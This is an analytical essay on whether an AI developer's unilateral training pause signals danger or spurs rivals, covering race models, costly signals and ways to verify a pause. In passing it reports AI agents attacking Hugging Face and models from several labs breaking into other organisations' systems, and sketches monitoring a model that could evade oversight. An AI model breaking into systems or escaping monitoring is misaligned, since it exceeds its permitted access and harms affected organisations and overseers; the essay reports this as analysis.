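The commenter's reasoning was that Anthropic has always said it would act on compelling evidence. If it ever stopped, something specific would have frightened its researchers, and the same thing ought to frighten specialists elsewhere. Any real gain in safety would come from persuading those specialists, and a show of moral seriousness would not do that. The commenter's example was OpenAI's board, which dismissed Altman in November 2023 for not being "consistently candid", did not publish proof, and had to take him back within days. Powerful people will not do something unusual on the strength of a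 vague statement, even from those best placed to know. (Publishing the evidence carries its own risk, since it may show rivals how to build the thing that caused the alarm.)

Events later in 2026 partly support this. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, a podcast episode from September, credited the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents with reaching the public after years of talk about extinction had failed to. But one guest, the writer Jasmine Sun, recalled that the attack was still a fairly small story in mid-August. It grew after detailed new reports showed that the attack had been much worse than people thought, and after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a public warning that spread far beyond the technology world. The reports and the resignation came at about the same time, so it is hard to know whether either would have been enough alone.

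A second commenter thought the governments in the story were implausibly helpful. If Anthropic stopped today without giving evidence, the commenter would think the decision irrational and feel ambivalent about it. The commenter thinks China wants relief from American export controls and mostly doesn't believe that AI threatens human survival. Anthropic's safety research might also collapse, because the company could no longer afford the computing power.

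The same commenter then described how a competent pause might go. Anthropic has three separate reasons for thinking a model safe: it isn't capable of causing a catastrophe, it has no inclination to, and monitoring would catch it if it tried. Suppose Anthropic is two months ahead of its rivals when tests show that at least two of these reasons no longer hold for its best model, and that the next model will be worse. It tries the easiest fixes first, such as adjusting the model's internal workings and having several older models watch it. When these fail, it retrains the model in different ways. After three weeks, 40% of the company is working on the problem and nothing has clearly helped.

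In the commenter's scenario, Anthropic has a month of its lead left when it decides to stop indefinitely and announce it, to put as much pressure as possible on the other leading developers. By then it has learned privately that they are seeing worrying behaviour in their own models. METR and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, review the evidence. Anthropic presents it to the other developers and shows that no known technique can fix the fault or even measure it. Amodei then goes to Congress with a draft policy and someone from the British institute, ideally with Altman also in the room, to argue that every company should be made to pause. A week later he speaks at the United Nations. The commenter claimed only that all this would put sensible government action "at least on the table".

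In this version, much less depends on the pause itself. Outside experts say the danger is real, so officials don't have to infer it from Anthropic's losses, and rivals already have reason to worry about their own models. Altman's stated condition for acting, that capabilities are outrunning safety, might then be met at OpenAI too. The weak point is the private contact between companies, which the sketch leaves to unnamed back channels. Another reader suggested a more reliable method. So that nobody has to go first in public, a chief executive could privately register a willingness to discuss a pause and would be put in touch with any others who had done the same.

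The fictional report's author accepted much of this, agreeing that it was implausible for governments to react so quickly or for all the reactions to happen together, though any one of them could happen. The author had wanted to explore how the world would respond to a pause, and to answer people who call a unilateral pause foolish because worse actors would carry on. The author still expected a pause to have large effects, but put the chance of adequate legislation below 50% even with a significant global effort to pass it.

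The second commenter replied that nobody can predict the response without first deciding what evidence the company would give. That seems right, and it is a serious problem for the warning view, because a developer may have strong reasons to give very little. The author described Anthropic as secretive, with employees who often say they can't talk about their work, and wondered whether it would prefer to stop training without telling anyone, unless leaks or worried senior staff forced it to explain.

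## The case that a visible pause makes others race harder

A developer that stops may have another reason to keep quiet, because the news could make its rivals hurry. People who hold this view think competitors and foreign states will take a pause as a sign that something powerful is within reach. They often add that a pause lets competitors catch up.

### Losing the lead

Anthropic argued in *When AI builds itself* that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" but would not create the wider deliberation that is missing. If a slowdown only let the least cautious developers catch up, everyone could end up less safe. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, agrees that a lone pause would accomplish little. He suggests that each laboratory may think it is more careful than its competitors and so conclude that it should keep going.

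By then Anthropic had already rewritten, on similar grounds, its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Under the old version, Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop training alone while competitors pressed ahead, Fortune (2026) reported.

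Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still promises a delay in some circumstances. If Anthropic has or is about to have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will hold back until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead". The clause doesn't define how long a lead must be to count as significant. Anthropic will also delay if all its close competitors have strong safety measures and its own are weaker. In April the company added that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases, and the July version keeps that wording.

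The clause about the lead could make a pause more revealing. In version 3.0, "highly capable" refers roughly to a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. If rivals knew Anthropic was delaying under this clause, they would know that it had such a model or soon would, and that it thought nobody else was close. They could not infer this from the November delay, because Amodei attributed it to a higher safety standard and described the leading American companies as close together.

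### What a rival could infer

A rival might infer from a pause that a large advance is possible and close. Developers cannot try every research idea at full scale, and they don't know in advance which ones will work. Suppose a rival thinks a certain method has a 10% chance of working. It costs 1 to pursue and is worth 5 if it works, so the expected return is 0.5 and the rival leaves it alone. Then a developer known to be using the method pauses. If developers pause 60% of the time when the method has worked and 10% of the time when it hasn't, the rival should now put the chance at 40%. The expected return rises to 2, and the rival goes ahead. This can happen even if the developer paused out of fear, because usually only a powerful model would frighten a developer.

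Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, come close to this argument. They write that states hide their progress because "even proof-of-concept demonstrations could lead to increased competition". But they study states racing for dangerous technologies such as advanced AI and biological weapons, and a demonstration reveals more than a pause, which leaves rivals to guess whether anything works.

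A pause may also suggest that the developer thinks it is ahead, since a company in second place has less time to spare. A rival that had given up on catching the leader might try again on hearing that the leader had stopped. Anthropic's June report warned that whoever continues while others pause "could inherit the lead". The suggestion of a lead could also discourage rivals. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) notes that in some earlier studies of patent races, firms disclose progress to signal their strength or to push cautious competitors out. But those firms keep going after they disclose, unlike a developer that pauses.

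Finally, outsiders may infer from a pause that the developer has something worth copying or stealing. In a passage of his November essay that StanislavKrym reproduced, Amodei wrote that the next models would need better alignment and security "than we had at that time". A foreign intelligence service could conclude that the next model would be valuable and that Anthropic did not yet trust its own defences to protect it. The delay limits what a thief could take, but the research behind the model may already be worth stealing.

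### A model in which knowing more raises the risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) contains an early formal argument that information can make an AI race more dangerous. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *μ*, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins.

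The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each losing team, where *e* stands for enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and his co-authors compare what happens when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, when each team knows only its own, and when every team knows everyone's. Teams that know nothing all choose the same safety level. Teams that know only their own capability take more care the stronger they are, because strong teams will probably win anyway.

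When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second team, written Δ. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team must lower its own safety below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth less than *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The second team therefore has no reason to overtake if

$$(1-e)s \ge s-\Delta, \quad\text{or}\quad s \le \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

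The leader sets its safety at Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead, or at 1 if Δ is larger than *e*. A leader that is only slightly ahead has to take large risks to stay ahead.

For two teams with enmity *e* = 1 and importance of capability *μ* = 2, the formulas give an average chance of disaster of 0% when teams know nothing, 33% when they know only their own capability and 42% when everything is public. Knowing nothing is never riskier than the other two cases. But public information can be safer than private information when enmity is lower and capability matters less. With *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 1, the risk is 56% with private information and 42% with public.

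Teams in the model cannot pause, but its formulas allow a rough estimate of what a pause would do. The table assumes two teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 and a pause in which the leader loses 0.4 of its capability. With these values, a team that knows only its own capability sets its safety at half its capability.

| Chance of disaster | Close race (leader 1.6, rival 0.8) | Distant race (leader 1.8, rival 0.4) |
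|---|---|---|
| No pause, capabilities private | 20% | 10% |
| Secret pause | 40% | 30% |
| Pause that makes both capabilities public | 60% | 0% |

In both races the lead effect alone adds 20 percentage points to the risk. Publicity adds another 20 points in the close race, because the leader has to hold off a rival that knows it could win. In the distant race publicity removes the risk, because the rival can see that it has no chance. These figures leave out any benefit from safety work done during the pause. They also depend on everyone learning exactly where both teams stand, which no real announcement would tell them.

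The model leaves out an important part of the racing view because it treats each team's capability as independent of the others'. A team that hears about a rival's breakthrough therefore learns nothing about its own chances of making one. The authors come closer to the racing view in a footnote. In 2013 they thought AI researchers were nearly in the position of teams that know nothing, since researchers knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be or which routes would lead to it. A pause that pointed to a successful route would remove some of that ignorance.

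### Adding luck to the race

Emery-Xu and colleagues start from the same choice between safety and speed, but in their model the stronger competitor does not always win. Two states each have a capability *x* and choose a safety level *s*, which leaves them with performance *k* = *x* − *s*. The chance that state *i* beats state *j* is

$$P_i=\frac{\exp(mk_i)}{\exp(mk_i)+\exp(mk_j)}$$

where *m* measures how decisive the race is. At *m* = 1, a state whose performance is 0.5 higher wins 62% of the time. At *m* = 6 it wins 95% of the time. With *η* for enmity, a state's expected payoff is

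$$s_iP_i+(1-\eta)s_jP_j$$

so each state cares about its rival's safety as well as its own, unless enmity is at its maximum of 1.

In this model, when capabilities are made public, states that find they are far apart compete less, while states that find they are close cut safety to win. If luck matters a great deal, cutting safety gives little advantage, and public information is safer than private information. If the race is decisive, public information is more dangerous. In the plotted example, with *μ* = 1.44 and *η* = 0.9, the switch between these two cases comes at *m* = 6.

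The model therefore supports the racing view most strongly for races that are both close and decisive. According to the paper, a race is likely to be decisive when the new technology is an iteration of an existing one, or when the competitors expect rapid progress. Frontier AI seems to fit. Anthropic describes most progress in the field as incremental, with developers making something larger, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. The leading American companies are also close together, although nobody has measured *m* for them.

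A pause might also persuade competitors that the race is more decisive than they had thought. The paper's example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the United States could forecast how long the work would take, and it increased its funding enormously. A pause could lead a government to increase its AI funding in a similar way if it convinced that government that success now depended mainly on effort.

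In one version of the model, a rival that races harder can raise the chance of disaster even if it loses, because the loser's precautions also affect safety. This would be the case if every competitor ran risky tests along the way. In this version, each state has less reason to be careful because it bears only part of the responsibility for the outcome. When states know nothing about their capabilities, enmity is 0.9 and both contribute equally to safety, they cut their precautions by up to 45%.

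The paper illustrates its results with cases from the Cold War. The United States knew about the Soviet satellite programme but underestimated its progress, and President Eisenhower gave speed a low priority. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, he gave speed a higher priority, and the United States launched a satellite within four months. South Africa, by contrast, built its nuclear weapons in secret and did not set off a race with its rivals.

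The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's exaggeration backfired in the missile race. He claimed that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force already believed it was far behind, and the United States began a rapid build-up. By 1961, when the United States learned that its estimates were wrong, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

The missile case is a better guide to a pause than Sputnik, because the Americans were reacting to something they could not check. But Khrushchev was trying to look strong, whereas a developer that pauses also gives up time. These cases were chosen to illustrate the paper's model, so they show that the mechanism is plausible but not how often it operates.

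### A model in which stopping spreads

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a more hopeful result. In its model, two firms develop a technology at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. As the leading firm advances, the chance of a disaster that ends both firms' profits stays the same or rises. The danger comes from developing the technology, so firms that stop can keep earning from what they have already built.

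A firm compares the percentage gain in profit from going further with the added risk of disaster. If another month would raise its profits by 3% and add a 1% risk, it continues whatever its rival does. If the month would raise profits by 1% and add a 3% risk, it prefers to stop as long as its rival stops too. When each firm can immediately see that the other has stopped, neither goes beyond the point where the risk outweighs the gain, because each knows that if it stops there, its rival will see this and stop too.

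Secrecy makes the outcome worse, because if firms are slow to detect that a rival has stopped, the race can continue indefinitely, making disaster certain. Faster detection usually helps, but when firms have only moderate trust in each other's rationality, it can tempt each of them to wait for the other to stop first.

Unlike the models in which information is dangerous, Fudenberg and Koh's model assumes that firms already know how far the technology has come and how dangerous it is, so they learn from a stop only that their rival has stopped. The argument that a pause makes others race harder depends on the pause revealing something about capability, which it cannot do here. Stopping is also permanent in the model, whereas a rival that sees a six-week delay knows the other company intends to start again and has much less reason to stop in response.

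*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models countries that choose either to pause or to race with a 15% risk of catastrophe, and argues that self-interest could lead them to a moratorium on superintelligence. But it also allows for doubt about whether superintelligence is possible at all, and notes that without this doubt a confident front-runner might be encouraged to race. A pause that persuaded a leading country that superintelligence was achievable could therefore make a moratorium harder to reach.

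### What rivals already know

The main reply to the racing view is that rivals are already going as fast as they can and know roughly where the frontier is, so they would learn little more from a pause such as a six-week delay. By Amodei's account, American companies' models are seldom more than a year ahead of Chinese models and are much closer to each other. Anthropic also publishes a good deal about its own progress. In June it reported that its best model could make a piece of AI training code about 52 times faster, up from about three times a year earlier. METR later published its estimate of how much Anthropic had sped up.

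The earlier example of a rival deciding whether to pursue a method shows why. If the rival already thinks the method has a 90% chance of working, the same pause raises its estimate only to about 98%, and the rival would have pursued the method without the pause.

The reply is fairly convincing for the November delay but weaker when a developer has something it hasn't yet shown. Anthropic held back Claude Mythos from February but did not announce the model until April, so rivals could have learned a great deal from an unexplained pause in March. Training runs are also "far easier to conceal than missile silos", as Anthropic put it, and public estimates of the frontier can miss what a company keeps to itself.

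The reply that rivals are already racing as hard as they can also doesn't hold if some of those who see the pause haven't started racing. A company may already be using every chip it can get, while a government may have barely begun to spend. The United States knew before Sputnik that satellites were possible, but it didn't treat them as urgent until the launch in 1957. A pause by a leading AI company could similarly make AI urgent for a state that had treated it as one priority among many.

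Even a company that is short of chips can race harder by taking fewer precautions, which is what racing means in the models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu. OpenAI halted some of its training in August, and in September it stopped more work and shelved a model. Earlier that month, Axios had quoted Jacob Coxon's complaint that OpenAI and Anthropic were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", but OpenAI could have gone faster without these precautions. It therefore still had precautions to give up if a rival's pause convinced it that a breakthrough was close.

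## The case that a pause says little, and what would make one believable

A pause can alarm a government or spur a rival only if they believe the company really stopped something and gave something up to do it. Sceptics doubt one or both. Some think a pause advertises a powerful product, or wins support for rules that suit the company. Others point out that nobody outside the company can confirm the pause happened.

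Anthropic's November delay drew all of these doubts, some from people who had long wanted AI companies to slow down. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that days before the company's stock market debut, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory. On the day of the debut, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters.

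### A pause as an advertisement

A company that calls its technology too dangerous is also telling people that the technology is powerful. Tech Trenches, a blog whose author programs with Claude every day, summed up years of such statements as a song: "It is so dangerous. We are so scared. Please regulate us." The blog noted that Anthropic published *When AI builds itself* three days after filing confidentially for its listing. It also noted that Amodei's September essay came ten days before the release of Claude Opus 5.5, and his November essay eleven days after the shares began trading. The blog conceded that it could not prove the timing was deliberate.

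These coincidences are weaker evidence than they look. By the blog's own account, Anthropic released new models on two dates between 1 September and 30 November, and in the same period published its prospectus and listed its shares. Of those 91 days, 70 fall within eleven days of at least one of these events, so an essay published on a random day would probably have been that close to one too.

The market reaction to Amodei's essay about slowing down is better evidence. In it, he wrote that Claude had sped up Anthropic's work on replacing outside suppliers' software. Shares in the business software companies Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell during trading that day, Mynavi News reported. Some investors apparently read the essay as news of what Claude could do, whether or not Amodei meant it that way.

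The delay had an obvious weakness as an advertisement, though, because Anthropic could not sell a model it hadn't trained. Tech Trenches complained that Anthropic had not delayed the products it could sell: "What sells this quarter arrived on schedule." That may be too strong, since Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reported that the hold on general releases had delayed some launches. Outsiders would need to know which launches, and by how long, to judge what the hold cost.

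### A pause as a case for rules

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, thought Amodei's proposed law would protect the companies already in front. According to Freedom Bunker, he argued that regulating developers with large legal teams lets them write the rules and shut others out. Tech Trenches likewise argued that a company that has just raised $81 billion can afford government tests, an embedded evaluator and a waiting period, while a laboratory trying to catch up would face the same costs with far less money.

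Critics had said similar things in July, when more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers, including Amodei, asked the US government to support an international effort to pace AI. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists accusations of virtue signalling and regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to serve themselves. Critics also objected that the industry was asking Washington to stop work the industry could stop itself. A unilateral delay partly answers that objection, but not the charge of capture. A company that expects a favourable law in return for looking careful may gain from a six-week delay even if it has found no danger.

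It isn't clear that this law would favour Anthropic. The developer whose models speed up its research the most would lose the most from waiting to use them, and that might well be Anthropic. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules, and companies that obey the law to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz, who disagrees with much of the essay, strongly agreed with both positions. Another reaction that Freedom Bunker quoted implied almost the opposite motive, that Amodei wanted the government to stop recursive self-improvement because Google might be achieving it first.

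A bill's text would reveal more about what Anthropic wants than a delay does. According to Tech Trenches, a 37-page draft the company had been promoting in Congress became public in October. It would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It would also have overridden some state rules. An Anthropic policy lead soon said the company would update the language on state law, and Amodei asked for much more in an essay six weeks after the first report. Anthropic may have changed its mind, but the delay doesn't show which version it would fight for.

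### A pause that nobody can see

The objection that outsiders can't check a pause applies even to a company with the best of motives. Tech Trenches pointed out that outsiders have only Anthropic's word for when pretraining was due to start and when it will actually start: "There is no version of this calendar that anyone else can audit."

Outsiders can't measure a delay in training because they can observe neither when a developer started a run nor when it could have started. If Anthropic announces in the spring that it has trained a new model, they won't know whether it could have started sooner. The company may have postponed a run that was ready, or it may just as easily have been waiting for chips or data and described the wait as caution.

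Without evidence, people guess at motives. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post noticed that six weeks would bring Anthropic close to the seating of the new Congress, which made them slightly more worried that the delay was fake. Another expected Amodei to fake a pause only if superintelligence were less than a few months away, because before then the company would lose trust and gain very little. If that is right, outsiders can trust such announcements now but not when superintelligence is close, which is when they matter most.

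Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune that the summer's pauses were a good first step, but that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

### GPT-2 and the charge of hype

The suspicion that AI companies use warnings of danger as publicity goes back to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019. Amodei led the research team that built it. The model had learned from the text of about eight million web pages to predict the next word, and it could continue a prompt with several fairly coherent paragraphs. OpenAI published a paper and a small version of the model but withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others and send spam.

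Many researchers accused OpenAI of hype. Journalists had tried the full model before the announcement, but most researchers could not examine it. Zachary Lipton, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, titled his blog post about the affair *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues* (2019). He thought OpenAI's technology was not very different from what others in the field were building, and asked what the company could achieve by withholding it.

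OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model on 5 November 2019, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two recent graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had already published their own model of the same size. They estimated the computing cost of reproducing OpenAI's model at about $50,000.

Outsiders could easily confirm this slowdown, since they could see that OpenAI had not released the full model. But they learned little about the danger from the decision, because OpenAI gave up so little by waiting. It was then a research laboratory with no product to sell, so it lost no customers, and it gained a great deal of attention. A laboratory with no real worries could have done the same. None of this shows that OpenAI was insincere, and the staged release did give researchers nine months to look for misuse. But the episode made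 later warnings harder to believe, and sceptics still cite it.

### Anthropic's first Claude

Anthropic's first slowdown was probably more expensive, and far fewer people noticed it. The company had a version of Claude in 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and started a rush to launch chatbots. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between its model and publicly available ones had narrowed.

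Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner analysed Anthropic's decision to delay Claude in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a CSET study of how governments and companies can make their intentions about AI believable. Alongside Fearon's sunk costs and tied hands, they considered installment costs, which an actor pays over time and can't recover, and reducible costs, which it pays at the start but may offset later. They classed the delay as an installment cost because Anthropic was accepting the loss of future revenue. They argued that by waiting until another company had released a comparable product, Anthropic showed it was willing to avoid the corner-cutting that ChatGPT had set off.

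They also thought that the signal had largely failed. Anthropic explained the delay in the middle of a long document on its website, where few people noticed it. (Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time, and Altman complained to her that the paper was too critical of OpenAI.)

Outsiders had better evidence for this delay than for the one in November 2026. Anthropic had published research on a conversational assistant in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT came out, so it clearly had something to hold back. It is harder to judge how much Anthropic thought it was giving up. In mid-2022 nobody had shown that a chatbot could attract tens of millions of users within weeks, so the sacrifice may look larger now than it did then. A costly signal reveals what an actor believes only through the loss the actor expects, which can be very different from the actual loss.

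### What the November delay cost

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial," which seems to conflict with the AI Futures Project's median estimate, reported by Lifland, that dangerous capabilities would arrive only two or three days later. If Anthropic was three months ahead of its nearest rival, six weeks would be almost half its lead.

The two figures measure different things. Amodei was describing Anthropic's position in a race between companies. The AI Futures Project models how AI speeds up AI research, and asks how much later AI will reach dangerous levels of capability. Its milestones include a system as good at AI research as the best humans, which could fully automate that research, and later a system that could do nearly all white-collar jobs.

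The estimated delay is so short because Anthropic's other research continues during the pause. Pretraining uses the methods a company already has to produce a model, while researchers develop better methods through experiments. A run that starts in January can therefore use whatever Anthropic has learned since November, and should produce a better model than the earlier run would have. The lasting loss comes mainly from researchers using an older Claude for six more weeks. As an illustration, not the group's own calculation, if the new model would have made research 6% faster, going without it for 42 days would lose about two and a half days of progress. If all research had stopped as well, the loss would have been the full 42 days.

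A waiting period has a larger effect in the same model because it applies repeatedly. Keeping to Anthropic's 14 days throughout AI's takeover of AI research would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require would delay that milestone by three and a half to five months, and the full automation of AI research by about two months. Lifland says these figures are highly uncertain, and they are based on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to an AI model.

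The estimate that the November delay put off dangerous AI by only two or three days doesn't show that Anthropic lost little by waiting. A company could lose customers and fall behind its rivals while hardly changing when dangerous AI arrives. Anthropic's own loss matters for judging its sincerity, while the estimate matters more to anyone hoping for more time to prepare.

Anthropic's financial loss was probably modest for a company of its size. The investor article *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026) puts its unaudited third-quarter revenue at $16.96 billion, or about $7.7 billion over six weeks. Customers kept the existing models, so most of that revenue was not at risk. If delaying the next model cost Anthropic 5% of those six weeks' sales, it would lose a little under $400 million. It had just raised roughly $107 billion from its listing and a private share sale, according to Asianet Newsable's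 *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes*. The loss would be larger if customers moved to a rival and stayed there.

Anthropic may not have lost much of its lead either. The commenter on StanislavKrym's post who listed Anthropic's other sacrifices also said that safety problems had forced OpenAI to slow down by about the same amount that autumn. If so, the gap between the two companies may hardly have changed. The commenter also suspected that Chinese developers were less of a threat than before, because American companies had made it harder to train new models on their models' outputs. A six-week delay in November may therefore have reduced Anthropic's lead less than the same delay would have a year earlier.

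### How investors reacted

Anthropic's shares were up roughly 7% when the market opened on 30 November, Nolan reported, and 15.9% by the close, WPXI reported. Tech Trenches inferred that the market "did not read six weeks as a cost".

The rise is poor evidence for that, because the prospectus disclosed the delay before the shares began trading on the stock exchange, so every market price could already reflect it. The essay added the delay's exact length and possible extension, the staff moves and the proposed law. The price change that day could at most show what investors thought of those additions.

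It can't show even that much, because other things were happening, including the purchases that MSCI's decision required index funds to make. *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indices* (Wang, 2026) cited an estimate that funds tracking the major indexes could buy more than $19 billion of Anthropic's shares in the first month. Such purchases don't always raise a price, though. Traders had known about the MSCI decision for more than a week and could buy in advance. SpaceX's shares fell nearly 7% on the day it joined the Nasdaq 100 in July, according to The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride*.

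The shares had also begun to recover before the essay. They hit a low of $73.85 on 25 November, then rose for six sessions in a row to a record $122.18 on 3 December, as CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* reported. By the last close before the essay, they were already 24% above the low. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* mentions speculation about strong November sales and reports that Anthropic was about to make an announcement on encryption. Over the weekend, people in the industry had been sharing a rumour that the company had found a way to defeat encryption with AI, though some experts thought the rumour was exaggerated or mistaken. An investor who believed it might have bought the shares for a reason unrelated to safety.

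### Who could check

An embedded evaluator, with nearly an employee's access, could check the most. The evaluator could read the training schedule from before the decision, see when the run starts and find out what the company used its chips for in between. Checking which research jobs used a new model would also show whether the company kept to the 14-day wait. Amodei wants the law to require such access so that evaluators can verify that safety practices "operate as described". He wrote in his November essay that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Tech Trenches objects that the essay doesn't say that anyone monitors the 14 days, or keeps or publishes a log of jobs.

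Evaluators would still miss some things. They could find the original start date in a planning document, but would struggle to tell whether the run would have started then. They also depend on the company for access and may not be free to publish what they find. METR had left Anthropic before the month pretraining was due to start, and the company's redactions kept most of METR's best evidence from the public.

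Under US law, investors can sue over an important falsehood in Anthropic's prospectus, usually without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. That makes it likely that by 26 October Anthropic had decided to delay pretraining by more than a month, partly to prevent theft. But the prospectus doesn't cover anything Anthropic decided later, including any change to the schedule. Shareholders can also sue over a chief executive's public statements, such as Amodei's essay, but they would generally have to show that he knowingly or recklessly misled them and that they lost money as a result.

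Securities law is also a weak check on this kind of exaggeration. If Anthropic had secretly started training in November, its shareholders would have got a new model sooner than they expected. They could claim a loss only if the share price fell when the truth came out. People who had relied on the delay for their safety would have no claim as investors.

Employees could expose an outright lie. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post argued that using the announcement as cover to race ahead would be so egregious that someone would report it. Anthropic's staff do speak up, as Jacob Coxon did when he resigned, and moving more than 100 people away from building models gives many of them some idea of what has changed. If 30 employees knew the delay was fake, and each independently had a 5% chance of saying so, the chance that at least one would speak up would be 79%. If only five knew, it would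 be 23%.

Better security can make a pause harder to verify. The restricted computing clusters that Anthropic now uses for its most sensitive models protect the weights but also leave fewer possible witnesses. Employees are also less likely to report a half-truth than a lie. If a training run was going to be late anyway and the company presented the delay as a safety decision, many of them might see nothing to report.

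Outside observers could also monitor how much electricity a data centre uses. A large training run needs a great deal of power for weeks, so if a site's power use fell to almost nothing, that would be good evidence that the company had stopped using it. But power use shows how hard the chips are working and very little about what they are doing. The same chips can run later stages of training, research experiments or Claude for paying customers. Cloud companies also run some of the data centres that Anthropic uses, and may serve other customers from the same site. Monitoring power could therefore test a claim that all computing at a site had stopped, but not the November delay, because Anthropic never said its chips would be idle and a genuine delay might leave power use unchanged.

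All four methods would work better if the developer made commitments before it had any reason to delay. Every few months, it could give an evaluator its training schedule and the conditions it had to meet before each run. The evaluator could later publish how many weeks late a run had started and which condition had delayed it, without revealing anything about how the model worked. Anthropic could still do something similar for the possible extension in January by telling an evaluator beforehand what would satisfy it. Outsiders could then find out whether Anthropic had kept to its terms.

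## Whether observers can tell danger from a breakthrough

Even if an evaluator confirmed that a developer had stopped a training run, outsiders would have to work out why. The developer might have found something frightening in its model, or made a large advance that it wanted to protect. A single pause can give the same observer good reason to think both explanations are more likely, although people who hold the warning view expect observers to think of danger and those who hold the racing view expect them to think of a breakthrough.

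### One pause, two conclusions

Bayes' rule gives the chance an observer should assign to each explanation after seeing a pause:

$$P(\text{explanation}\mid\text{pause})=\frac{P(\text{explanation})\times P(\text{pause}\mid\text{explanation})}{P(\text{pause})}$$

To estimate how likely an explanation is after a pause, the observer multiplies how likely it seemed beforehand by how likely the developer would be to pause if it were true, then divides by the sum of these products for all the explanations. In the table, "leap" means a large advance that rivals have not made, and "danger" means a serious hazard in the developer's own model. The starting chances and the chances of a pause are invented and do not describe any real company.

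| What the developer has found | Chance before | Chance of a pause | Product | Chance after a pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leap and danger | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.0300 | 0.446 |
| Leap only | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.0040 | 0.060 |
| Danger only | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.0160 | 0.238 |
| Neither | 0.86 | 0.02 | 0.0172 | 0.256 |

After the pause, an observer's estimate of the probability of a breakthrough rises from 0.10 to about 0.51, and the estimate of the probability of danger rises from 0.10 to about 0.68. An official who takes the pause as a warning and a rival who takes it as a sign of a breakthrough could both be reasoning correctly.

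How much a pause raises belief in a leap depends heavily on the starting chances. In the table, danger is present in 60% of cases with a leap but in less than 5% of cases without one. Suppose instead that the observer thinks leaps and danger are unrelated, each with a 10% chance. The starting chances, in the same order, are then 0.01, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.81. After a pause, belief in danger still rises to about 0.62, but belief in a leap rises only to about 0.21.

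In this example, observers infer a breakthrough mostly because they already believe that danger accompanies capability. The smaller rise to 0.21 comes from the assumption that a developer with a breakthrough is more likely to pause. If the developer's decision depended only on danger, belief in a breakthrough would stay at 0.10.

Developers encourage the belief that danger and capability go together. In June, Amodei used Claude Mythos as his main example when he wrote that "the evidence of AI's incredible power, as well as its risks, has become undeniable". The year's incidents only partly support the link. Between July and September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. According to KTVU, Meta's model got onto the internet because of a mistake in the test set-up, and Google's guessed passwords or found them in a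 public repository. A model needs some skill to break in, but observers can infer little about which developer is ahead from a pause over a problem that all four share.

An observer who dismisses the danger can still infer a breakthrough. Using the table's chances of a pause, an official who thinks AI is never dangerous and initially puts the chance of a leap at 0.10 should raise it to about 0.36 after seeing a pause, because a developer with no leap and no danger would hardly ever pause. If a government considers AI risk a myth, a pause meant to alarm it could therefore leave it thinking mainly about the breakthrough.

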